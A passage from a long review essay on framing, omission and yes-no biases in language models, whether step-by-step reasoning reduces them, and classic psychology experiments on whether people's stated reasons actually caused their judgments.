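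Kraishan suggests that in the loss aversion scenarios the models may be choosing whatever pays most on average, which would produce the reversal. The two versions would then differ in something relevant to the choice, so answering them differently wouldn't be a bias. The loss aversion scores make up roughly a third of the overall magnitude, so this possibility also weakens the main comparison.

Kraishan also added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect. With so few scenarios, the fall was not statistically significant (p = .057). The instruction would be easy to test further.

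### Where reasoning did help

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, found that reasoning clearly helped on questions with a correct answer. They assembled 300 arithmetic problems that compare two people. In an invented example, Ann buys three tickets at $12 and Bea buys four at $9, so both spend $36 and the right answer is "equal". The researchers varied the wording, for instance by asking whether one person had spent more or by remarking that one of them often spends less. Neither change affects the arithmetic.

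The researchers measured how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. When six models had to answer in one word, the prompt's wording often affected which mistakes they made. Wrong "equal" answers were rare under neutral wording but rose to as much as 94% when the prompt included the word "equal". When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in free text, most of the error rates fell below 30%, though the wording still had some effect.

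Reasoning may have helped so much because it let models work out the arithmetic. Even under neutral wording, models wrongly answered "more" in 26% to 93% of the cases where they could make that mistake. This suggests that a model often fails at the arithmetic when it has to answer in one word, and a leading word in the question can then sway its guess. Once it writes out 3 × 12 = 36 and 4 × 9 = 36, it has less need to guess, so the wording influences it less, even if it doesn't notice that influence.

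Remarks did not always steer models toward the word they contained. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a remark containing "less" led to wrong "more" answers in 51% to 58% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% for a remark containing "more". This may be because the remark was about one person and the answer had to be about the other, so "Ann often spends less" suggests that Bea spends more.

A question's wording could also affect how models stated the answer after a correct calculation. In one condition, models had to put their reasoning and answer in separate fields of a structured format. Shafiei and colleagues found that models often solved the problem but phrased the answer with the word from the question. If Bea had spent more and the question emphasized "less", the model might answer that Ann spent less. That answer is true, but it counted as an error because the label was supposed to describe Bea.

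Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. They classified certain answers as biased and scored each model by how often it avoided them, rather than comparing its answers to two wordings of a question. In their example of framing, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and the other has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because subtracting 11% from 100% shows that 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

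They report that the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek-R1 models resisted framing better than other models of similar size, with no comparable gain on other biases. These DeepSeek-R1 models are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate the original DeepSeek-R1. The published scores allow a closer comparison between six of these smaller models and, for each, an ordinary Qwen2.5 or Llama model of the same size.

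| Bias | Average change in resistance score (0 to 1) | Pairs where the reasoning model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.26 | 6 of 6 |
| Prospect theory (avoiding a possible loss at the cost of a better average) | +0.07 | 6 of 6 |
| Interpretation (reading a meaning into an ambiguous event) | +0.06 | 5 of 6 |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | +0.01 | 3 of 6 |
| Availability | −0.01 | 2 of 6 |
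| Anchoring | −0.01 | 3 of 6 |
| Overattribution (blaming character instead of circumstances) | −0.05 | 3 of 6 |
| Confirmation | −0.12 | 1 of 6 |

The benefit for framing is large but varies. It was 0.46 for the pair with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and only 0.02 for the pair with 70 billion, where the ordinary model already did fairly well. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than whether they reason. The researchers used software to find each answer by matching text and checking whether nearby words were positive or negative, which may work less well when a model discusses every option at length.

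Kraishan argues that the framing results of the two studies are compatible, since both suggest that reasoning models aren't swayed by frames the way people are. But the non-reasoning models in Kraishan's data also showed the reversed framing effect, so the reversal doesn't explain the difference Knipper and colleagues found between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Does it matter whether a model can calculate the answer?

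These results may be mixed because reasoning helps when a model can work out and check the answer, but helps less when the question calls for judgment. That would fit how developers train these models.

The comparison of the six pairs fits this fairly well. The surgeon example can be solved with one subtraction. In Knipper and colleagues' example for prospect theory, a player chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble that pays 150 on average, so a calculation identifies the answer they count as unbiased, although a cautious player might reasonably take the certain coins. In their anchoring example, someone reads that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates and must estimate the state's population. The population can't be calculated from the prompt, and anchoring is one of the biases that didn't improve. The small gain on interpretation doesn't fit, because the example describes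 a room full of people who start laughing as you walk in, which leaves nothing to calculate.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) comes closer to testing the explanation directly. Payne gave models stories about business, sports, careers and international crises. Each story has one version that describes an opportunity to gain something and another that describes a threat of losing it. The model chooses among three options that are each worth half a point on average: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2, from safest to riskiest, then subtracted the average score for the gain version from the average for the loss version.

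Across seven stories, Claude Sonnet 4's average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.57 both with and without extended thinking. Payne also found no systematic difference between the reasoning models and the rest. But Payne asked every model for a rationale along with its decision, so the comparison is between longer and shorter reasoning. In one example, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, goes through all three options before choosing.

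More seriously, some stories describe different situations in their gain and loss versions. The largest shift came from a story about a championship game with two minutes left. In the gain version the score is tied, and the models chose the safe option 89% of the time. In the loss version the team is 15 points behind, and they chose the riskiest option 86% of the time. A coach who is 15 points down has a good reason to gamble, so most of this shift is probably not a framing effect. Excluding that story, Claude's average shift is 0.37 without thinking and 0.39 with it, so the story doesn't explain the lack of a benefit from thinking. But the other stories also change more than the wording. The career story, for instance, is about widespread layoffs in one version and emerging fields in the other.

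Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. GPT-4o judged the options equally good in 196 of 200 runs and o3 in all 200, whether the problem was about gains or losses. When Payne made the models choose, both took the safe option every time, so their preference no longer depended on the frame.

This is striking support for the idea that calculation protects a model from framing, but Payne changed two things at once. The mathematical problem removed the emotive language. According to o3's written reasoning, it also defined value as proportional to points, which amounts to an instruction to ignore risk, whereas the stories did not specify an attitude to risk. Either change could have made the framing effect disappear.

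In the military stories, o3 correctly calculated the average value of the options about 85% of the time, but it was still more willing to send forces when a story described a threat to its territory than when it described an opportunity to gain some. The calculation doesn't settle the choice, because the options have equal value. So o3 has to look for a deciding consideration in the story, where a threat makes deterrence seem important and an opportunity makes caution seem wise. In one answer, it finds that the options have equal value, says the difference lies in "downside risk vs. strategic signalling", and deploys its forces. In another, it does the same calculation and negotiates.

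### What breaks a tie

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices made without written reasoning. Twelve non-reasoning models chose between two investments, labeled A and B, by producing a single token. In some questions the two investments were identical, so a model with no position bias (a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears) would give A and B equal probability.

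The researchers compute an index by dividing the gap between the two probabilities by their total and subtracting the result from 1. A 50–50 split scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.84, but seven of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below 0.02, which means position almost completely determined their choice.

When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favored it in every pair, after a correction for position. To make this correction, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and took half the difference between the two scores. The correction can make a model look better than its raw answers. Suppose being listed first adds 2 to an option's score and being the better investment adds 1. The first option then leads by 3 when it is better and by 1 when it is worse. Half the difference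 is 1, which correctly identifies the better investment, but the model would usually pick the worse one when it is listed first. According to Buchanan and Foster, this kind of instability appears only when the options are close in value.

If so, an irrelevant feature may matter less when one option is clearly better, even for a model that doesn't reason. A second possible explanation for the mixed results, then, is that irrelevant cues act mainly as tie-breakers. Payne designed the gambles to be equal on average, and Tversky and Kahneman did the same with the options in the disease problem. In the surgeon question, one option is better (89% against 83%), but seeing this requires a subtraction. Reasoning might help there by revealing the better option, and might do little for gambles that remain tied after every calculation.

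Like position, an irrelevant extra option also affected these models. When Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, all twelve models shifted their odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, some only slightly and others a great deal.

Buchanan and Foster also showed that a model can lose its position bias without learning to reflect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further so that its choices matched a chosen attitude to risk, and its index for identical investments rose from 0.84 to about 0.99, although it still answered with one token. Their main experiments don't test whether longer reasoning would have a similar effect, which they call "the natural next question".

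### Consistency from inflexible answers

A model can also become consistent by giving the same answer to nearly everything. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* may describe a case like this. According to a machine-generated summary, which is weak evidence for the details, the study gave reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google ten medical scenarios designed to bring out biases in doctors. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible, and the models' answers differed significantly from those of practicing physicians in every scenario.

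If a model recommends surgery in 99 runs out of 100, changing the wording has little room to show an effect. The recommendation may rest on good reasons that hold under any description, or on a fixed rule, like that of the people in the earlier example who never gamble with lives. Researchers can tell which by changing something that ought to matter, such as the patient's chance of surviving the operation, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

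### A sharper test

None of these studies varied both whether the model reasons and whether the question has an answer it can calculate. A version of the disease problem could vary both. In half the questions, the programs would save the same number of people on average, as in the original. In the other half, one program would certainly save more. For instance, "220 people will be saved" under one program, while "400 people will die" under the other, leaving 200 survivors. The difference would be small in some of these questions (20 survivors, as here) and large in others (300). Each model would answer every question in both wordings, with its reasoning on and off.

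If calculation protects a model from the effect of wording, turning on reasoning should remove most of that effect whenever one program is better, even slightly, but leave it when the programs are tied. If wording is mainly a tie-breaker, models should resist it when one program is much better, with or without reasoning.

The tied questions also involve a possible calculation, since a model can use subtraction to put each outcome in the other wording. But it can choose an answer without doing this, and a longer chain of thought gives it more room for the subtraction but no reason to do it. A further condition could tell the model to restate each outcome as both survivors and deaths before choosing, much as Kraishan had models restate the numbers. If that instruction reduced the effect and extra tokens alone did not, the content of the reasoning would matter more than its length.

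## Paired-wording tests of models on moral and social questions

Moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should report a colleague who illegally gives free medicine to the poor, rarely have an answer that can be calculated. Researchers therefore check whether a model's answers to two versions of a dilemma are consistent, rather than marking them right or wrong.

### The same dilemmas for people and models

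Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, made an unusually direct comparison by giving people and models the same problems. The first study compared a representative US sample of 285 people with four chatbots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 13 of the 22 problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models either gave advice or answered as a participant would.

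In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction even more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, and it persists even when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped.

In the nine group problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a job you hate because it helps many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time in these cases, and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both versions. A preference for inaction alone would have led the models to selfish choices whenever altruism required action, and altruism alone would have led them to generous choices in both versions. The models seem to have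 had both tendencies, which cancelled out when altruism required action and reinforced each other when it didn't.

In Cheung and colleagues' second study, which included 474 people, most of the models leaned toward answering "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people didn't share. 404 Media illustrates it with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You could be asked "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" The choice is the same, but "no" means staying in the first case and leaving in the second, so these models' advice flipped with the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception among the models.

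A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap.

People and models were given the same items, but a person can think over a dilemma about a roommate before answering, while all four models date from before developers commonly trained chatbots to reason at length. Dolan reports that the biases appeared under different prompting methods, which slightly eases this concern. But the study doesn't show how a reasoning model would compare with a person on these dilemmas.

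### Where the "no" came from

To look for the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first was trained only to continue text. The second had further training (fine-tuning) as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

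Developers commonly train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect contradictory answers to reworded questions. One likely reason is that a rater who sees a single answer has nothing to compare it with. "No, don't leave the meeting" and "No, don't stay" can each sound sensible, and only someone who has read both will notice that they conflict.

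This evidence covers one family of models. The absence of bias in a model that was never trained as a chatbot is also hard to interpret, because a model that answered at random wouldn't lean toward "no" or toward inaction either. But if Cheung and colleagues are right, the biases are weak evidence of what neural networks in general can grasp, since a network with the same design and different training didn't have them.

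### The injured deer

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured on the road. You are traveling with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for you to say yes before killing the deer. In the second, the friend will kill it unless you intervene.

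| Question | If you answer "yes" | If you answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer? | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

A person who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and a person who thinks it should not will give the reverse answers. Someone who answers "no" both times is consistent only in choosing to do nothing. That leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other, so the answers can't express a view about what should happen to the deer.

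Lee and colleagues put each version to a model in a separate call and sort the pairs of answers into three rates, which add up to 1:

- The omission bias rate is the share of scenarios in which the model answers "no" to both versions.
- The action bias rate is the share in which it answers "yes" to both.
- The frame-consistent rate is the share in which it answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and so favors the same outcome twice.

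Because the model never sees the two versions together, it can't become consistent by repeating its first answer, as LeBoeuf and Shafir's students could.

The two versions differ in what will happen if you do nothing, as well as in wording, so this is not quite a framing effect. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent the same harm, and on that view answering no to both versions can sometimes be defended. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show whether acting or not acting is morally better.

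The friend is a further complication. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of this role so that a model would not say "no" out of obedience. But if the friend knows about injured animals, their decision that this one should die is some reason to think it should, and going along with it isn't obviously a mistake.

### Results for eight models

With no written reasoning allowed, the eight main models answered as follows.

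| Model | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |

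The first three models are only about as consistent as coin tosses. Unlike coin tosses, however, they don't produce equal numbers of double yeses and double noes, so their inconsistency isn't random.

Gemini-2.0-Flash has the lowest omission bias of the eight models and the highest action bias. It contradicts itself in 29% of scenarios, nearly twice as often as Llama-3.1-70B, but most of its contradictions favor intervening. It would look like the best model if judged by omission bias alone, but it ranks third for consistency.

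Within each of the three families, the larger model had less omission bias. Lee and colleagues don't claim that this holds generally, because models of different sizes can also differ in training. They tested five other models, whose omission bias ranged from 0.060 for GPT-4o to 0.252 for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.179. None of the thirteen models was a flagship of late 2026.

These rates would be lower for moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues selected contested ones. They had GPT-5 rewrite each dilemma from an existing collection of ambiguous ones as a pair, which produced 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered every pair five times, as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. Lee and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one role consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the opposite. The eight models'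 average omission bias was 0.30 on the selected pairs, compared with about 0.12 on a sample of the rest.

That difference fits the suggestion from Buchanan and Foster's investment experiments that irrelevant features act mainly as tie-breakers. Lee and colleagues also report that omission bias rose with the number of different answer pairs the five roles gave. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the four possible answer pairs are consistent, so whenever the roles gave three different pairs, at least one role must have answered inconsistently.

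### "No" as a word and "no" as inaction

In every OMIT question, "no" means doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found that most of their models leaned toward "no" even when it meant acting. A model with that tendency would look omission-biased in OMIT whether or not it favored inaction. Researchers could distinguish the two biases by adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" A model biased toward inaction should answer "yes" to this, while one biased toward the word "no" should still answer "no".

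GPT-4o's results hint that a model's tendency to say "no" affects its omission bias. In the early version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, it was the only model without this tendency, and it had the lowest omission bias of the thirteen models in Lee and colleagues' study. But this is only one model, and according to 404 Media's figures, it too had a gap of at least 9.8 points on the Reddit dilemmas.

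Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the sources of yes–no bias more thoroughly, using twenty dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and 1.35 million trials. Huang independently varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing something, the order of the answers, and their labels. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models looked nearly unbiased when Huang simply flipped the question, but they favored one kind of verdict regardless of the word or position that expressed it. So a model can pass a simple paired-wording test and still be biased.

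Asking for reasoning changed the mix of these influences without removing them. Letting models state their decisions in free text, which a separate model then transcribed, did help. The results then agreed well with a graded measure of each model's views that involved no yes-or-no answer (median correlation 0.87). The results of yes–no tests therefore seem to depend partly on the form of the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments.

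### Reasoning before an answer and after it

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts to get more than a "yes" or "no" from a model, but each prompt still shows only one version of the dilemma.

- Reasoning first: the model thinks step by step and then answers.
- Principle first: the model states its general moral position on the situation in one sentence, without the words "yes" or "no" or the question's own verb. It then applies that principle to the question.
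- Arguing against an answer: the model gives a tentative answer, writes one sentence making the strongest case for the opposite, and gives a final answer. This adapts "considering the opposite", a method that psychologists proposed for people.
- Imagining the reverse: the model gives a tentative answer with a reason, then imagines the situation with the default reversed and judges it afresh. Finally it answers the original question.

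| Prompt | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Reasoning first | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Arguing against an answer | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagining the reverse | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

These are averages over the eight models. In all eight, asking the model to reason first lowered omission bias, and asking it to imagine the reverse raised it. The effects of the other two prompts were not consistent across models.

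The biggest exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose omission bias rose from 0.491 to 0.896 when it stated a principle first and to 0.963 when it imagined the reverse. Those two prompts ask for the final answer in a different format from the others, with both options on one line, which a small model may have handled badly. Without this model, reasoning first and principle first do about equally well (0.106 and 0.109).

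Reasoning before answering reduced average omission bias by 16 points but raised action bias by 8, so only about half of the improvement was a gain in consistency. The models' answers no longer favored inaction on average, but they were still contradictory in 28% of scenarios, down from 36%.

One success involves the doctor whose colleague illegally gives away medicine. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was about to be submitted. With reasoning, it focused on the patients' need for the medicine in both versions, so it declined to report in one and withdrew the report in the other. This pair of answers is better, and it is consistent because the patients' need was the same in both versions. The model didn't get there by noticing that the default had influenced it, since it saw only one version at a time.

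### Whether early commitment explains the pattern

Lee and colleagues attribute this to premature commitment. They suggest that a model initially favors doing nothing when a dilemma is difficult, and that if it has to answer immediately, its later reasoning will justify that answer. A model that first works out what matters morally can apply the same view to both versions, and so answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

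This is an interpretation, because the prompts differ in more than the timing of the answer. The prompt to argue against an answer allows only one sentence of argument, while the prompt to reason first sets no limit. The prompt to imagine the reverse includes the phrase "if no one acts", which may draw attention to doing nothing.

The explanation also doesn't account for the whole pattern. Models commit immediately in the baseline too. If later reasoning only defended the first answer, arguing against it should have left omission bias near the baseline of 0.300, but it rose to 0.404. Some models must have been changing "yes" to "no". The instruction to argue against the first answer could cause this by itself, since a model that starts with "yes" has to write the best case against acting. That case may sway a cautious model more than the case for acting sways one that starts with "no". Researchers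 could check this by comparing tentative and final answers. They could also have a model write the same arguments with and without a tentative answer at the start, to isolate the effect of committing early.

Lee and colleagues looked for moral principles in the chains of thought from 517 cases where a model had answered "no" to both versions in the baseline. With reasoning, 52% of these cases became consistent, 34% stayed at two noes and 14% became two yeses. Principle-like language appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent and in 45% of those that didn't change, which fits their account. But it also appeared in 62% of the cases that switched to two yeses, so it was associated with abandoning inaction whether or not the answers became consistent.

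Reasoning made the model inconsistent on some pairs it had previously answered consistently. The published rates imply that it said yes to both wordings in about 250 pairs after reasoning, compared with about 110 before. It had previously said no to both wordings in only 73 of those pairs, so at least 60 must have been pairs it answered consistently before reasoning.

Lee and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't show whether a person who reasons before answering about the deer would be more consistent than a model that does the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to argue both sides, and Wall and colleagues varied which side people argued first. Their results resemble the OMIT results, but they can't settle the comparison either, because their experiments used other problems and other measures.

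### Stereotypes under reworded questions

Wording can also affect how strongly a model relies on social stereotypes. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) studied this in *DEFRAME*, partly with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes that leave out the information needed to answer. In an invented example, a man and a woman have just taken a math test, and the question is either who did badly or who did well. The options are the man, the woman and "unknown", and "unknown" is the correct answer to both questions.

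Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. The bias score is positive when answers lean toward the stereotype and negative when they lean against it. On questions about disability, for example, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. Someone who tested it with only the positively worded questions would conclude that it leaned against the stereotypes. Across eight models, bias was on average about twice as large under negative wording.

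The direction depended on the task. All eight models gave more harmful free-form answers to requests involving stereotypes when the requests were worded positively, perhaps because a stereotype is harder to recognize when it sounds like a compliment. In a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, Gemma-3-12B favored non-binary people over men, but favored men when the question was reversed.

Some of these rewordings change the meaning. Lim and colleagues pair "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but a person could believe one and not the other, so different answers to such pairs aren't necessarily inconsistent. This is less of a worry in BBQ, where nothing in the scene supports either answer.

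Lim and colleagues found that existing prompts for reducing bias often lowered average bias without closing the gap between wordings. In their method, DeFrame, the model answers the question, considers it in the opposite wording, writes guidelines for treating the groups fairly, and uses them to revise its first answer. On BBQ, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on average.

DeFrame asks for an answer before any reasoning, as do the two prompts that backfired in OMIT, so answering first doesn't always make a prompt backfire. The tasks may explain the difference. In BBQ, "unknown" is the right answer to both wordings, and a guideline such as "don't infer ability from gender" leads directly to that answer. OMIT has no such option, and a consistent model has to give opposite answers to the two wordings.

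For the same reason, a model could do perfectly on these BBQ questions by always answering "unknown", though it would then get the BBQ questions that include the missing information wrong. Lim and colleagues compare their method, DeFrame, to slow thinking, but they supply part of the correction themselves, since they already know that wording is the problem and instruct the model to look at the other wording.

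### Reasoning and gender stereotypes

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary chain of thought reduces gender bias when the prompt doesn't mention wording. The study concerns reliance on stereotypes rather than framing, because it didn't compare two wordings of a question. Five models answered questions from four benchmarks, including BBQ, either immediately or after an instruction to think step by step. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an answer that went against the stereotype, and a version of "cannot be determined", which was always correct.

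Thinking step by step raised the share of correct answers in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 2. On BBQ, Llama-3-8B rose from 43% to 76% and Mistral-7B from 64% to 95%. But on SocioEconomicQA, a benchmark about gender and social class, QwQ-32B fell from 85% to 68%, even though it was the only one of the five models that its developers had trained specifically to reason.

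On all four benchmarks, QwQ-32B also leaned further toward stereotypes after reasoning. Pearman and colleagues measure this lean on a scale from −1 to 1, and on one benchmark it doubled from 0.35 to 0.70. Qwen2.5-32B scores −1 on a benchmark where it correctly declined to answer 99.9% of the time, so the scores appear to count only the answers that named a gender. A model that nearly always declines is therefore scored on very few answers.

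Pearman and colleagues also examined the internal workings of three of the models. Attention heads are components of a language model that set how much each earlier word influences the next step. When a model was about to give a stereotypical answer, certain groups of heads put more weight on the stereotypical words, and reasoning made this weighting more balanced overall. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict a model's answer from its internal state. The probes usually predicted answers well with or without a chain of thought, which Pearman and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning reduces the bias only superficially.

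The probes don't quite support that conclusion. Pearman and colleagues trained them to predict which kind of answer the model would choose, and any model about to choose an answer must carry information about that choice somewhere. A model that had fully overcome its stereotypes could still be easy to predict. The uneven benchmark results are better evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably help.

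The reasoning chains give some idea of why reasoning helps only sometimes. Three of the researchers labeled 257 chains by hand, then trained classifiers to label 27,308 more. Of the seven behaviors they looked for, only stating that the question didn't provide enough information was associated with correct answers. Logical coherence made little difference, and some coherent chains still ended in a biased answer. In other cases, the final answer contradicted the reasoning before it.

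## Tests of whether stated reasons caused the judgment

When a chain of thought argues for one answer and ends with another, the stated reasons can't have determined the final answer. The stated reasons for a reflective correction may not have caused it either. Suppose a student writes "the wording shouldn't matter" and changes her answer. If she would have changed it anyway, just because somebody asked her twice, she didn't correct it for the reason she wrote down.

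Reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful by omitting a factor that affected the answer or by citing one that didn't. To detect either fault, researchers have to change a factor, see whether the answers change, and compare the result with what the explanations mention. Reading an explanation isn't enough, however sensible it sounds. Psychologists ran such tests on people decades before anyone ran them on language models.

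### Causes that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the answers they were designed to prompt (in this case, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, though nearly all could still recall them. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

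The stocking study is stronger evidence than the word-pair study. If 10% of students would have named the target without the word pairs, about half of those who named it after memorizing them would probably have named it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be a complete explanation. Even for the others, the word pair may have worked only because Tide was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their cues may often have been just one of several necessary causes, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

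People also report influences that aren't there. When a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a film, 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but the noise had no detectable effect on the ratings. If those students had raised their ratings to compensate, they would have made an accurate judgment worse.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked what caused a judgment, they infer a plausible cause rather than recall the actual one. The best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses about its causes as the participants did. On this account, people can still be right about themselves when the real cause is obvious. Someone who has never heard of framing is unlikely to think of the word "saved" as a cause. A psychologist might, but she would be applying what she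 knows about people in general.

Nisbett and Wilson also argue that many effects on judgment exist only because people are unaware of them, and that people who knew about order effects, for example, would correct for them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count against this, since philosophers who already knew about framing were no less affected by it. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that knowing about framing in general is different from noticing it in the judgment you are making.

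Another limit of the studies that matters for the comparison with models is that Nisbett and Wilson asked for explanations seconds or minutes after the judgment. They acknowledge that people might do better if interrupted while making the judgment or coached in observing their own thinking.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The choice-blindness experiments that Buckner describes let researchers detect when an individual's explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

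Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and the figure was no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed. Even with unlimited viewing time and two quite different faces, they caught no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair, which can't have been the reason for choosing a blonde.

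The explanations on ordinary trials may still have been true. Someone who says she likes a smile may well have chosen the face for its smile. But the experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation isn't good evidence that the stated reason caused the choice, because people give equally confident and detailed explanations when it could not have.

Most people also don't care about choosing between strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper holding some of the original statements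 then stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath, so that "forbidden" became "permitted" while the person's rating stayed the same. The experimenters asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings.

| Statements | Reversals noticed at once | Noticed at once or reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | 34% | 44% |
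| Current controversies | 49% | 50% |

Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Careless reading can't easily explain this, because the experimenter restated each position ("so you do agree that...?") before asking for reasons. Weak opinions explain only part of it. Participants noticed reversals more often when their original rating was strong, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at either end of the scale.

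Most of the people who did notice the altered rating immediately changed it back, usually remarking that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. This was easier than correcting a framing effect, because they only had to compare the page with an opinion they had expressed minutes earlier.

An invented reason can also influence later judgments. For example, a person who has just argued for surveillance may find it more acceptable. Earlier work in Sweden found that swapping participants' answers changed their voting intentions, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in Argentina. Participants in the Argentine study were also less confident in swapped answers than in unswapped ones, even when they hadn't noticed the swap, so they apparently kept some of their original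 opinion.

### Moral judgments without reasons

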